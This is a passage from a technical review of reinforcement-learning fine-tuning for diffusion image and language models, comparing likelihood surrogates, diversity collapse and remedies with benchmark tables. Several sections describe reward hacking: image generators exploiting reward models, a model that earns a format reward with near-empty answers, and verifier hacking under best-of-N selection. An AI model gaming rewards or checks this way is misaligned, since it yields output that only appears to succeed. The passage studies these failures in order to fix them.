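The reverse KL is part of the problem because it increases by at most 0.69 nats when a model drops one of two equally common styles. By comparison, shifting each of the 65,536 numbers in a compressed image by 1% of the noise at a single late step adds 3.3 nats to the path KL. If developers lower $\beta$ enough to permit new textures, the penalty for losing a style is almost zero.

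With PickScore as the reward, DiverseGRPO reached a DreamSim distance of 0.152 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, compared with 0.128 for Flow-GRPO, and 0.158 on FLUX, compared with 0.138. Its PickScore was also slightly higher on both models, so the extra variety did not come from a lower reward. But Liu, Huang and colleagues left the KL penalty out of their Flow-GRPO runs because it slowed training, so these results do not show whether DiverseGRPO's penalty works better than the usual KL penalty.

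The DRIFT experiments include that comparison. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after tuning on PickScore, which Liu, Li and colleagues rescaled to 0–1. Their DreamSim values are on a different scale from DiverseGRPO's.

| Method | PickScore (trained) | DreamSim distance | Recall | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.173 | 0.647 | 1.000 | 72.7 |
| GRPO | 0.735 | 0.376 | 0.069 | 36.2 |
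| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.741 | 0.401 | 0.083 | 39.1 |
| GARDO | 0.854 | 0.444 | 0.139 | 43.1 |
| DiverseGRPO | 0.859 | 0.440 | 0.127 | 42.6 |
| DRIFT | 0.913 | 0.469 | 0.172 | 44.0 |

At almost the same reward, the KL penalty, with a weight of 0.001, recovered only about 9% of the DreamSim distance that GRPO had lost. A stronger penalty might have recovered more. DiverseGRPO had 10% more variety than the penalised run and a higher reward. With HPSv2 as the training reward, however, the DreamSim distances were almost equal (0.407 and 0.403), and DiverseGRPO had the lower Vendi score (31.5 against 35.7).

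DRIFT had the highest reward and the most variety of the tuned models in the table. Recall and the Vendi score are fairer tests of its success than DreamSim distance, which it trains on. DRIFT's scores on both are still far below the original model's.

### Remedies that need the missing likelihood

Language-model developers often counter collapse with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's outputs are. The entropy of a diffusion model's finished images depends on their likelihood, which cannot be computed. Tan and colleagues show that rewarding the entropy of the denoising steps instead has no effect in flow models. Each step is a Gaussian. The noise schedule sets its width and tuning moves only its centre, so its entropy never changes and the bonus has zero gradient.

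The chain rule shows where the lost variety goes:

$$H(x_{0:T})=H(x_0)+H(x_{1:T}\mid x_0).$$

The left side, the entropy of the whole path, is fixed. If the finished images lose entropy, the paths leading to each image must gain the same amount. The model still takes many different paths, but more of them end in similar images.

Two other remedies have the same problem. GX-Chen and colleagues propose MARA, which raises the reward of good outputs that the original model rarely produces. It adjusts the rewards so that $r(x)+\beta\log p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$ is equal for all good outputs, which makes them equally likely at the optimum. They report that MARA increases variety without reducing quality in language models and in models that generate molecules as text, where $p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$ can be computed.

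*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* divides each outcome's reward by its probability under the current policy. Diffusion models cannot compute such probabilities for finished images, so methods for images use perceptual distances and clusters, which can count defects as variety.

### Do surrogates deepen the collapse?

Answering this would require comparing image variety across training runs that differ only in the likelihood surrogate and stop at the same reward. I found no such comparison, though one may exist. Choi and colleagues changed the likelihood estimate but did not measure variety.

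Lee and colleagues redesigned the reward-gradient estimates of several methods and plotted reward against variety, measured with DreamSim. The redesigned methods traded off reward and variety no worse than the originals. This suggests that a different estimator need not reduce variety, but the comparison includes no model with exact likelihoods.

A tuned model could be clearly narrower than the ideal optimum because its network cannot represent that optimum, as in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, so narrowness alone would not prove that the surrogate was at fault. Suppose the network can learn either a broad policy with a reward of 0.95 and a divergence of 1 nat, or a narrow one with a reward of 0.99 and a divergence of 6 nats. Even with exact likelihoods, the penalised objective is higher for the narrow policy whenever $\beta$ is below $0.04/5$, or 0.008.

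The reward and the objective are therefore enough to explain severe collapse, and no one has measured any further effect of the surrogates. Researchers could estimate the ideal optimum's variety without a likelihood by generating many images with the original model, weighting each by $e^{r/\beta}$ and measuring the variety of the weighted set. They could then compare this with the variety of a tuned model at the same average reward. The comparison would work best for lightly tuned models, because at a divergence of 5 nats only about one in 150 of the original model's images would have much weight.

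## LLaDA: preference tuning of diffusion language models

Image quality has no exact measure, so a flawed reward is always a possible cause when a tuned image model gets worse. The cause is easier to isolate in diffusion language models, because researchers mostly train them on puzzles, mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. If training on such a reward makes it fall, the cause is probably the likelihood estimate or the optimiser rather than a flawed scorer. Much of this research uses LLaDA, an openly released model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 2.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

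### Filling in blanks in any order

A masked diffusion language model adds noise to text by replacing tokens with a mask symbol. Training masks a random share $t$ of the tokens in a text, and the network predicts them from the visible tokens on both sides. Generation starts with an answer made entirely of masks. The network predicts every masked token, the sampler keeps some of the predictions, and the process repeats until no masks remain.

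Unlike an ordinary language model, a masked model can reach the same text by filling in its tokens in any order, and ten tokens already have 3.6 million orders. Let $p_\theta(y\mid\pi)$ be the product of the token probabilities for the order $\pi$. If the sampler reveals one token at a time in random order, then

$$p_\theta(y)=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_\pi p_\theta(y\mid\pi),\qquad \mathrm{ELBO}_\theta(y)=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_\pi\log p_\theta(y\mid\pi).$$

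The gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood therefore measures how much an answer's probability varies between orders. Suppose a two-token answer has a probability of 0.25 in either order. Its likelihood is 0.25, and its ELBO is $\log 0.25$. If training changes the probability to 0.4 in one order and 0.1 in the other, the average is still 0.25, but the ELBO falls to $\log 0.2$. An importance ratio based on the ELBO would drop to 0.8 even though the answer is as likely as before.

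A perfectly trained network has no gap, because all orders describe the same distribution. If the answer is "New York" half of the time and "Los Angeles" otherwise, then "New" and "York" each have a probability of one half when predicted first, and the other word then follows with certainty.

Real decoders add another mismatch because they often reveal several tokens at once, choose the positions where the network is most confident, and work through the answer block by block. A decoder that filled in both words of the city's name at once would write "New Angeles" a quarter of the time. Tang and colleagues point out that the deployed decoder therefore samples from a different distribution than the one whose likelihood the ELBO bounds, so even a perfectly tight bound would leave an error.

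### LLaDA 1.5: four estimates in one score

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA 1.5*, tuned LLaDA with DPO. They replaced each log-likelihood in the DPO loss with an ELBO, so the score for a preferred answer $w$ and a rejected answer $l$ combines four of them:

$$s=\beta\big[\mathrm{ELBO}_\theta(w)-\mathrm{ELBO}_{\mathrm{ref}}(w)\big]-\beta\big[\mathrm{ELBO}_\theta(l)-\mathrm{ELBO}_{\mathrm{ref}}(l)\big].$$

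The loss is $-\log\sigma(s)$. To estimate an ELBO, the program hides a random share $t$ of the answer, adds up the log-probabilities of the hidden tokens and divides by $t$. The estimate is correct on average but noisy. When $t=0.1$, for example, the estimate for the whole answer is based on the log-probabilities of only a tenth of its tokens.

The score estimate $\hat s$ is also right on average, but the loss computed from it is not, because $-\log\sigma$ is curved. Suppose the true score is 0 and the estimate is equally likely to be 2 or −2. The correct loss is 0.69, but the estimated losses are 0.13 and 2.13, which average 1.13.

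The noise also distorts how much each pair counts in training. DPO weights a pair's gradient by $\sigma(-s)$, which is small if the model already ranks the pair correctly. The same noise raises the average weight from 0.12 to 0.26 at a true score of 2, and lowers it from 0.88 to 0.74 at a true score of −2. Training therefore gives too much weight to pairs the model already ranks correctly and too little to those it gets wrong.

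Zhu and colleagues prove that controlling the variance of the score controls both errors:

$$\text{bias}\le\mathbb{E}\Big[\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)}\Big],\qquad \text{added variance}\le 4\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)\big].$$

The first bound holds because the slope of the loss never exceeds 1, so an error in the score changes the loss by at most the same amount. This bound is loose when the noise is small. The curvature of the loss never exceeds one quarter, which gives a second bound on the bias of one eighth of the variance. At a variance of 1, the second bound is 0.125 and the first is 1.

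Their method, variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO), reduces the noise by using eight samples per ELBO, drawing a new masking level $t$ for each sample, and applying the same masks to the current and reference models. Sharing masks cancels much of the error in the difference between the two models, as sharing noise does in image models. The table shows how these choices affected the score's variance and results on three benchmarks: GSM8K, HumanEval (programming) and Arena-Hard (open-ended requests).

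| Masking levels × masks per level | Shared masks | Variance of the score | GSM8K | HumanEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | yes | 44.0 | 80.1 | 50.6 | 13.5 |
| 1 × 4 | yes | 7.3 | 81.4 | 48.2 | 13.8 |
| 4 × 1 | yes | 2.2 | 82.8 | 51.2 | 13.9 |
| 8 × 1 | yes | 1.0 | 83.3 | 52.4 | 14.3 |
| 4 × 1 | no | 2,183.7 | 82.0 | 47.0 | 15.6 |

Using more samples improved scores on all three benchmarks, but variance predicts the scores only loosely. Variance was about a thousand times higher without shared masks, yet the GSM8K score fell by only 0.8 points and the Arena-Hard score rose. Zhu and colleagues suggest that independent masks expose the model to more varied data.

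The final model trained for one epoch on 350,000 preference pairs. Its score rose from 78.6 to 83.3 on GSM8K, from 10.0 to 14.3 on Arena-Hard, and from 62.2 to 66.2 on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions. Its competition mathematics score barely changed, going from 42.2 to 42.6. On GSM8K, the version with one sample per ELBO gained 1.5 points over the original model, and using eight samples added another 3.2.

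VRPO reduces noise but not the gap between the ELBO and the likelihood. Zhu and colleagues consider this gap negligible for a well-trained model and argue that the symmetry of the DPO loss reduces its effect. The first argument applies to the model before tuning. The second holds only if tuning changes the gaps of the preferred and rejected answers equally. But widening the rejected answer's gap raises the score, so training on this loss encourages unequal changes. A single epoch may have been too short for this to matter.

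The gap causes more trouble in another use that they propose, which is to estimate a KL penalty from the difference between two ELBOs. With $D$ for the gap, that estimate averages

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\Vert p_{\mathrm{ref}})-\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[D_\theta-D_{\mathrm{ref}}].$$

If tuning widens the model's own gap, the penalty understates the drift. DPOK's path KL, by contrast, can only overstate it.

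### Estimating the likelihood of new answers

Online reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it has just generated, so it needs likelihood estimates at every update. An early method, d1 (Zhao and colleagues, 2025), estimates the likelihood by masking the entire answer, running the network once, and multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens. This needs little computation but ignores how the tokens depend on each other. In the city example, "New York" would get an estimated probability of one quarter instead of one half, and "New Angeles" would also get one quarter.

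Pan, Tao and colleagues (2025) prove in *d-TreeRPO* that such one-step estimates become more accurate as the model becomes more confident. If a token's probability is at least 0.9 both in the single pass and during decoding, its estimated log-probability is off by at most 0.105. They therefore add a loss that makes the model more confident late in training. This makes the estimates more accurate but the answers less varied. Because less variety limits exploration, they keep the loss weak at first.

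Most later methods use the ELBO. It has the weakness already described, that lowering it does not guarantee a less likely answer. Wang and colleagues' SPG, the sandwiched policy gradient, uses the ELBO only for good answers. For bad ones it lowers an upper bound on the log-likelihood, which up to a constant is

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_i\log\mathbb{E}\big[w(t)\,\mathbf{1}[\text{token } i \text{ is masked}]\;p_\theta(y_i\mid y_t)^{\alpha}\big],\qquad \alpha\ge 1.$$

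The ELBO has the logarithm inside the average, and this bound has it outside. Suppose the network gives a bad token a probability of 0.9 with one set of visible words and 0.1 with another, for an average of 0.5. Lowering the 0.1 to 0.001 reduces the average only to 0.45, but it lowers the average logarithm by 2.3 nats, a large improvement if training uses the ELBO. At $\alpha=1$, the upper bound falls by only 0.1 nats. To lower the bound substantially, training has to reduce the 0.9 that makes the bad token likely.

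SPG's implementation is less exact than its theory. It takes the logarithm of an average over a few samples, which gives a biased estimate. Wang and colleagues also found that the upper bound alone could make training unstable, so they blend it with the ELBO. They mask answers block by block to imitate the decoder, so SPG's gains may come partly from reducing the mismatch with the decoder.

Tang and colleagues compared their own method, GDSD, with other methods on LLaDA-8B. The table shows accuracy averaged over answer lengths of 128, 256 and 512 tokens. In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. MATH500 is a set of competition math problems. ESPO forms one ELBO-based ratio for each whole answer.

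| Method | Likelihood estimate | Sudoku | Countdown | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned LLaDA-8B | – | 15.7 | 18.7 | 75.9 | 37.0 |
| d1 | one step | 22.2 | 33.9 | 78.0 | 37.7 |
| SPG | lower and upper bounds | 82.4 | 69.9 | 84.2 | 38.4 |
| ESPO | ELBO | 86.0 | 81.0 | 82.4 | 39.5 |
| GDSD | none | 89.4 | 83.1 | 85.4 | 40.6 |

The one-step estimate did clearly worse than the others on the puzzles. ESPO outperformed SPG on three of the four tasks without using an upper bound, so it does not seem to be a decisive disadvantage that the ELBO bounds the log-likelihood only from below. The comparison is rough, though, because some of the scores come from earlier papers and the training setups differed.

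### DiPOD: watching the bound drift

In DiPOD, Jiang and colleagues set out to show that tuning loosens the bound. They trained a model that writes two tokens, each either A or B, in random order. It has only four possible answers, so they could calculate the exact likelihood and its gap from the bound throughout training. The gap started at zero. Over 1,500 updates on fixed rewards of 0.7 to 1, it grew substantially when training used only the ELBO. With SPG, the gap stayed smaller but still grew.

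DiPOD adds a small multiple $\lambda$ of the ELBO's gradient for every answer the model generates, good or bad. In a method that uses only the ELBO, this is the same as adding $\lambda$ to every advantage:

$$A\,\nabla\mathrm{ELBO}_\theta+\lambda\,\nabla\mathrm{ELBO}_\theta=(A+\lambda)\,\nabla\mathrm{ELBO}_\theta.$$

With an exact likelihood, such a shift would change nothing on average, because the gradient of the log-likelihood averages to zero over a model's own samples. With the ELBO, what remains is

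$$\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[\nabla\mathrm{ELBO}_\theta]=\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[\nabla\log p_\theta]-\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[\nabla D_\theta]=-\,\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[\nabla D_\theta],$$

so the extra term narrows the gap without otherwise changing the average update. In the two-token model, it kept the gap under control for both methods.

Jiang and colleagues then trained LLaDA-8B with $\lambda=0.05$, keeping the other settings and the random seed the same. The next table shows accuracy for answers of 256 tokens.

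| Task | Untuned | ELBO | ELBO with DiPOD | SPG | SPG with DiPOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.2 | 81.5 | 83.2 | 84.2 | 84.9 |
| MATH500 | 32.4 | 36.6 | 37.0 | 37.8 | 40.0 |
| Countdown | 16.8 | 12.5 | 75.4 | 52.0 | 80.1 |
| Sudoku | 6.7 | 6.9 | 25.8 | 25.1 | 97.6 |

The Countdown results for the ELBO are the clearest sign in these experiments that a surrogate caused a failure. Training left the model worse at the task than before. Adding one term raised accuracy sixfold, even though that term would have no effect on average if the likelihood were exact. A faulty reward cannot explain the difference, because both runs used the same reward.

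The size of the benefit is much less certain. For SPG, DiPOD lowered Countdown accuracy from 68.8 to 44.5 at 128 tokens and from 70.3 to 55.5 at 512. Averaged over the three lengths, SPG scored 63.7 without DiPOD and 60.0 with it. The 80.1 at 256 tokens also depends on a narrow range of settings, since a weight of 0.03 gave 55.5 and a weight of 0.07 gave 52.7.

The SPG baseline was also unusually weak at that length. It scored 52.0 on Countdown and 25.1 on Sudoku at 256 tokens, compared with 70.7 and 88.2 in Tang and colleagues' comparison. Jiang and colleagues report that results differ substantially between random seeds, and that Sudoku runs tend to settle near 25%, 40% or 100%. A score near 100% from a single run could therefore be due in large part to luck.

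They also did not measure the gap in LLaDA itself, where it cannot be computed exactly. The extra term might also reduce the second mismatch. Because the answers come from the decoder and not from the random-order distribution, the term trains the network to imitate its own decoder.

### Could noise be the cause instead?

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* that when they trained all of a diffusion language model's weights with GRPO, the reward collapsed abruptly after about 300 steps. They attribute this to random errors in the importance ratio. Errors in the log-ratio add up over a whole answer, and the exponential magnifies them. They observed an estimated ratio of around 100,000 for a single answer, which takes an error of 11.5 nats, or 0.045 per token in a 256-token answer.

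PPO and GRPO clip some ratios, but they deliberately leave a bad answer's ratio unclipped when it is above the upper limit. The model seems to have made that answer more likely, and a large update corrects the mistake quickly. This is sensible when the likelihood is exact, but when it is a noisy estimate, a random error can multiply the update by 100,000. The model then moves far from the version that generated the answers, which makes the next ratios even noisier.

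StableDRL, their remedy, clips every ratio and divides the update by the sum of the clipped ratios, so no update can be larger than the largest gradient of a single answer. With this change, training remained stable for more than 1,000 steps. On LLaDA-8B, accuracy reached 83.5 on Countdown and 91.5 on Sudoku, compared with the best earlier results of 81.0 and 90.1. *Relative Score Policy Optimization for Diffusion Language Models*, by Yu, Xu and colleagues, describes a related problem, in which high rewards amplify inaccurate ELBO-based estimates and destabilise training.

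Noisy ratios cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhong and colleagues also saw the reward collapse when they fixed the ratio at 1, which removes that noise. DiPOD's account could explain this result, since the gradient of a loose ELBO still points in the wrong direction. But the cause could also be unrelated to diffusion. According to *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026), ordinary language models can also collapse when the ratio is always 1, because clipping then never limits an update.

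*CPGD* (2025) reports a similar collapse in QwenVL2.5-7B, a vision-language model with exact likelihoods. Its ratios became highly unstable under GRPO and several related algorithms, and training collapsed midway. A version of GRPO that also limited the ratio for bad answers reduced the instability. StableDRL's clipping works similarly, so its success does not prove that the likelihood estimate caused the original collapse. A collapse on its own is therefore weak evidence against a surrogate. DiPOD's comparison is stronger evidence because its extra term should have no effect on average when the likelihood is exact.

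### Training without a ratio, and at a larger scale

GDSD, short for guided denoiser self-distillation, avoids the ratio altogether. Tang and colleagues start from the ideal tuned model, the old one reweighted by the exponential of the advantage, and train the network's predictions for masked tokens to match it. Without the KL penalty, the loss is essentially

$$\Big(\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid y_t)}{p_{\mathrm{old}}(y\mid y_t)}-\psi A\Big)^2,$$

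where $y_t$ is the partly masked answer and $\psi$ sets the strength of the update. A bad answer gets a finite target. With $\psi A=-0.5$, training aims to make the hidden tokens together 0.61 times as likely as before, and pushes back if they become less likely than that. Nothing in the loss estimates the probability of a whole answer, and the answers may come from any decoder.

The method is still approximate because the network predicts masked tokens independently, so it cannot fully represent a target that favours "New York" and "Los Angeles" but not their mixtures. Tang and colleagues also omit a normalising constant. One version of GDSD compensates by subtracting the average log-probability over the vocabulary at each position.

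On Dream-7B, another diffusion language model, average Sudoku accuracy was 81.3 with GDSD, 91.4 with its centred version and 71.8 with ESPO. On Countdown, GDSD scored 67.5, the centred version 83.5 and ESPO 66.8. Training rewards on LLaDA-8B also rose more steadily with GDSD than with ELBO-based methods. These results show that good performance doesn't require an ELBO ratio, but GDSD changes the whole loss, so they don't show how much harm the ratio had done. The paper's claim that biased ratios can cause collapse relies on Zhong and colleagues' experiments.

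In *Revolutionizing Reinforcement Learning Framework for Diffusion Large Language Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead used a trajectory-based method, TraceRL. It trains on the decoding path the model followed, which brings training closer to actual use.

The ELBO has nevertheless worked at a much larger scale. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *LLaDA2.1*, applied it to models with 16 and 100 billion parameters. These models write blocks of tokens in order and fill in each block in parallel. For an answer with blocks $y^1,\dots,y^B$, the estimated log-ratio is

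$$\log\hat\rho=\sum_n w_n\sum_{b=1}^{B}\big[\log p_\theta(y^b\mid z_n)-\log p_{\mathrm{old}}(y^b\mid z_n)\big],$$

where $z_n$ contains the answer at masking level $t_n$ together with a clean copy. Each block can use only the clean text of the blocks before it, so the network can score all blocks in one pass. With one token per block, the model would be an ordinary language model and the ratio would be exact. Smaller blocks should therefore leave less room for the orders to disagree.

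The 100-billion-parameter model averaged 73.5 over 33 benchmarks in the mode that favours quality over speed, up from 72.4 for its predecessor. Bie and colleagues also let the model overwrite tokens it had already written, so reinforcement learning may account for only part of the gain. Overwriting creates further routes to the same answer, which an estimate based on masking alone would leave out.

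### Collapse is not reward hacking

In all of these failures, the trained reward fell, fluctuated or stopped improving, whereas reward hacking would have raised it. The tasks also leave little room for hacking. A completed Sudoku grid, for example, is either correct or not, so a higher rate of correct grids is a real improvement.

Centring GDSD's predictions made the training reward on LLaDA-8B more stable but sometimes lowered test accuracy. On Countdown, accuracy for 512-token answers fell from 82.8% to 75.0%. Tang and colleagues suspect overfitting to the training tasks. The drop resembles reward hacking but did not come from a flaw in the reward, because the test used the same kind of puzzle and the same definition of a correct answer as training.

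Pan and colleagues warn that using learned reward models to score intermediate steps risks reward hacking, and they rely on checkable answers instead. LLaDA 1.5 comes closest to ordinary preference tuning, since its developers used a reward model to select training answers. Its scores improved on all nine benchmarks, which gives no sign of hacking, but none of the benchmarks measures variety. Although these experiments did not demonstrate hacking, they provide little evidence about what would happen if a diffusion language model were trained for a long time on a learned reward model.

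Even checkable rewards can have loopholes. Tang and colleagues' mathematics runs, like those of d1, also reward the correct format, which a model can produce without solving the problem. *CPGD* reports an example of this failure in a model with exact likelihoods. Some of its policy-gradient methods left out the importance ratio and avoided the collapse seen with GRPO, but the model's answers shrank to little more than the marker that opens its reasoning, which was enough to earn the format reward.

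## Janus-Pro: reward hacking where the likelihood is exact

Janus-Pro combines an exact likelihood with learned rewards, whereas the diffusion language models had approximate likelihoods and mostly checkable rewards. Openly released by the Chinese company DeepSeek, it generates images much as an ordinary language model writes text. It represents a picture as a sequence of a few hundred tokens from a fixed visual vocabulary and outputs the probability of each in turn. Importance ratios and KL penalties can therefore use true log-probabilities, provided that training scores the tokens with the same classifier-free guidance as the sampler. If a failure also appears in Janus-Pro, it does not require a likelihood surrogate.

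### What each reward did to the images

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the one-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps. They compared four rewards: HPS, the object detector Grounding DINO, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt (ORM), and HPS combined with the detector.

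Each run mainly improved the scores closest to its own reward. Training on HPS also raised the aesthetic score but lowered the detector and ORM scores. The detector and ORM runs showed the opposite pattern, with lower scores for looks and for freedom from distortion. PickScore did not rise consistently in any run. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier, more moderate gains.

HPS led to pictures with vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours, while the detector and ORM led to simple scenes centred on the requested objects. These features are specific to the reward used, like the numbers that DDPO's model wrote into its pictures.

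Hong and colleagues plot only the first 1,200 steps of the HPS run because its metrics began to collapse soon afterwards. If HPS also fell then, the collapse was training instability, not reward hacking. But the detector's score had fallen earlier, while HPS was still rising.

Under all four rewards, the trained model also produced images with structural faults, including warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, and a human body with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues regard these artifacts as the universal form of reward hacking, but their training curves show only that training failed to remove them. Scores from a model built to detect artifacts did not meaningfully improve under any of the rewards. Training may not have created the faults, since a small generator draws malformed objects before any tuning.

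### Reward models that overlook broken objects

To find out why the faults persisted, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair had the same prompt, but humans saw artifacts in only one. The table shows how often each scorer preferred the clean image. For accuracy, a tie counts as half a correct answer.

| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
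|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

With 202 pairs, guessing would usually be right between 43% and 57% of the time. HPS is therefore indistinguishable from chance, and the aesthetic score tends slightly to rate the flawed image higher. In one pair showing shoes and a wooden chair, HPS gave the clean image 0.329 and the flawed one 0.336.

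The detector's accuracy is low for a different reason. It tied on 71% of the pairs, because a warped chair still counts as a chair. When it gave the two images different scores, it favoured the clean one 78% of the time. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes such ties as equivalence classes, in which a simplified reward gives very different outputs the same score. A tie does not train the image generator to draw the object properly. HPS never ties, but on this kind of fault its errors nearly cancel its correct choices.

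Reward models also miss errors in what a picture shows. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested them by giving them one image with a correct and an incorrect description. ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 scored 50 to 52% on WhatsUp, a test of object positions, and 54 to 57% on Winoground, where two captions arrange the same things differently.

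The newer HPSv3 scored 67% on Winoground, but the vision-language model it was built from had scored 83% before preference training. Su and colleagues attribute the drop to the training data. The two images in an ordinary preference pair often differ in style as well as content, so a scorer can predict people's choices from style alone. Adding pairs with one image and two descriptions preserved much more of the original model's ability without lowering accuracy on human preferences.

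### Adding a penalty for artifacts

ArtifactReward is Hong and colleagues' remedy. It asks an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts, and uses the probability of "no" as the reward:

$$R=\frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}.$$

A loop changes only the wording of the question and leaves the model's weights fixed. It collects misjudged images, generates criticisms of the current wording, rewrites it and keeps the versions that classify best. This takes about 200 labelled images. If these overlap with the 202 test pairs, the 80% accuracy is optimistic.

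Hong and colleagues then repeated the training with ArtifactReward added to each reward, using both the small model and a seven-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o rated the realism of the models' images on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require general knowledge, such as knowing that "traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival" means mooncakes.

| Training reward | 1B: alone | 1B: with ArtifactReward | 7B: alone | 7B: with ArtifactReward |
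|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

Every reward raised the small model's judged realism, including HPS, which raised it from 0.355 to 0.452. An oversaturated picture can still be more realistic than a weak model's earlier output, so these runs improved the images overall while adding new faults.

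Reward hacking is clearer in the larger model. HPS raised its judged aesthetic quality from 0.553 to 0.653 but lowered realism from 0.547 to 0.475 and consistency with the prompt from 0.434 to 0.416. Perhaps the small model had so much room for improvement that the damage did not show in its average.

GPT-4o may also miss many artifacts. A related model, GPT-4.1, detected only about 41% of the artifacts in a test reported in *Diagnose-to-Generate* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026). On EvalAlign, a benchmark that uses a different model as judge, HPS training slightly lowered faithfulness at both model sizes, from 0.764 to 0.757 and from 0.869 to 0.854.

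Adding ArtifactReward raised realism in every configuration, by 0.06 to 0.19. It often lowered the aesthetic rating, which fits its effect on exaggerated colours. The judges on these benchmarks are multimodal models too, so part of the gain may come from scoring biases they share with Qwen. ArtifactReward also misranks 39 of the 202 pairs, so long training could exploit its mistakes.

### The nearest diffusion experiment

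*Diagnose-to-Generate* reports a similar blind spot in the flow model FLUX. HumanRefiner, an independent detector of malformed people, found no anomalies in 42.2% of the original model's images. Training with ordinary Flow-GRPO raised this only to 44.5%. The paper's own method, which uses a reward model that marks each defect with a box and penalises the generator at that location, reached 74.8%. Human raters preferred this method's images to the original model's 82.5% of the time, but preferred Flow-GRPO's images to the original model's only 42.1% of the time.

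However, the more informative reward was not enough by itself, because the result also depended on how training explores and assigns credit. The method adds sampling noise only late in denoising, so a hand stays in roughly the same place in all the images being compared. Without this change, the score on the paper's own benchmark of structural quality fell from 85.6 to 70.3, close to Flow-GRPO's 69.5.

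The FLUX and Janus-Pro runs are not closely matched, because they differ in generator size and quality, rewards, and training prompts. Some of Janus-Pro's faults may also come from generating images token by token, which FLUX does not do. The two Janus-Pro models show that reward-specific damage and indifference to artifacts can occur without a likelihood surrogate. Measuring how much a surrogate adds would require a diffusion model of similar quality, trained on the same prompts and rewards and compared at the same score.

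### Selecting images without any training

Best-of-$N$ sampling also removes the surrogate, because it leaves the generator's weights unchanged. It generates $N$ images for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward, so it needs no importance ratio, gradient or likelihood.

Even so, its drift from the original model has an exact formula. Rank every possible image by reward, and let $u$ be the share of the model's images that score lower. For a random image, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of $N$, its density is $Nu^{N-1}$, because the other $N-1$ images all have to score lower. If ties never occur, the KL divergence is therefore

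$$\mathrm{KL}=\mathbb{E}\big[\ln N+(N-1)\ln u\big]=\ln N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

This gives 0.64 nats for four images and 3.6 nats for 100. Selection also cannot make any image more than $N$ times as likely as before. In the earlier example, one in 10,000 pictures had a defect that the reward model overrated. The best of 100 would have this defect about 1% of the time, compared with 69% at the optimum for $\beta=0.1$.

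A toy model shows that over-optimization is still possible. If true quality and the scorer's error both follow standard Gaussians, the best of 100 images has an average quality of 1.8, and error adds another 1.8 to its score. Quality keeps rising with $N$, but more slowly than the score. Now suppose that one image in 1,000 has a quality of −3 but gets an undeserved bonus of 10 from the scorer. Average quality is then about 1.0 for the best of 10, 1.3 for the best of 100, and −1.1 for the best of 1,000. *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) makes the general point for language models that a larger set of candidates is more likely to contain one with a large error in its favour.

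Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, observed over-optimization from selection and named it verifier hacking. They generated images of ImageNet objects and kept those that a classifier recognised most confidently. With more candidates, the Inception Score, which also rewards confident recognition, kept rising. But beyond a certain point FID got worse, and recall fell, which indicates lost variety. The classifier rated each image separately, so the selection did not favour a varied set. Searching only near one starting noise reduced the problem.

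The same approach did little damage on FLUX. The search budget was equivalent to 96 images per DrawBench prompt. The last column shows ratings out of 100 by the language model Gemini.

| Selected by | Aesthetic score | CLIP score | ImageReward | Gemini rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.3 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.0 |
| CLIP score | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.2 |
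| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.1 |
| Average rank on all three | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.2 |

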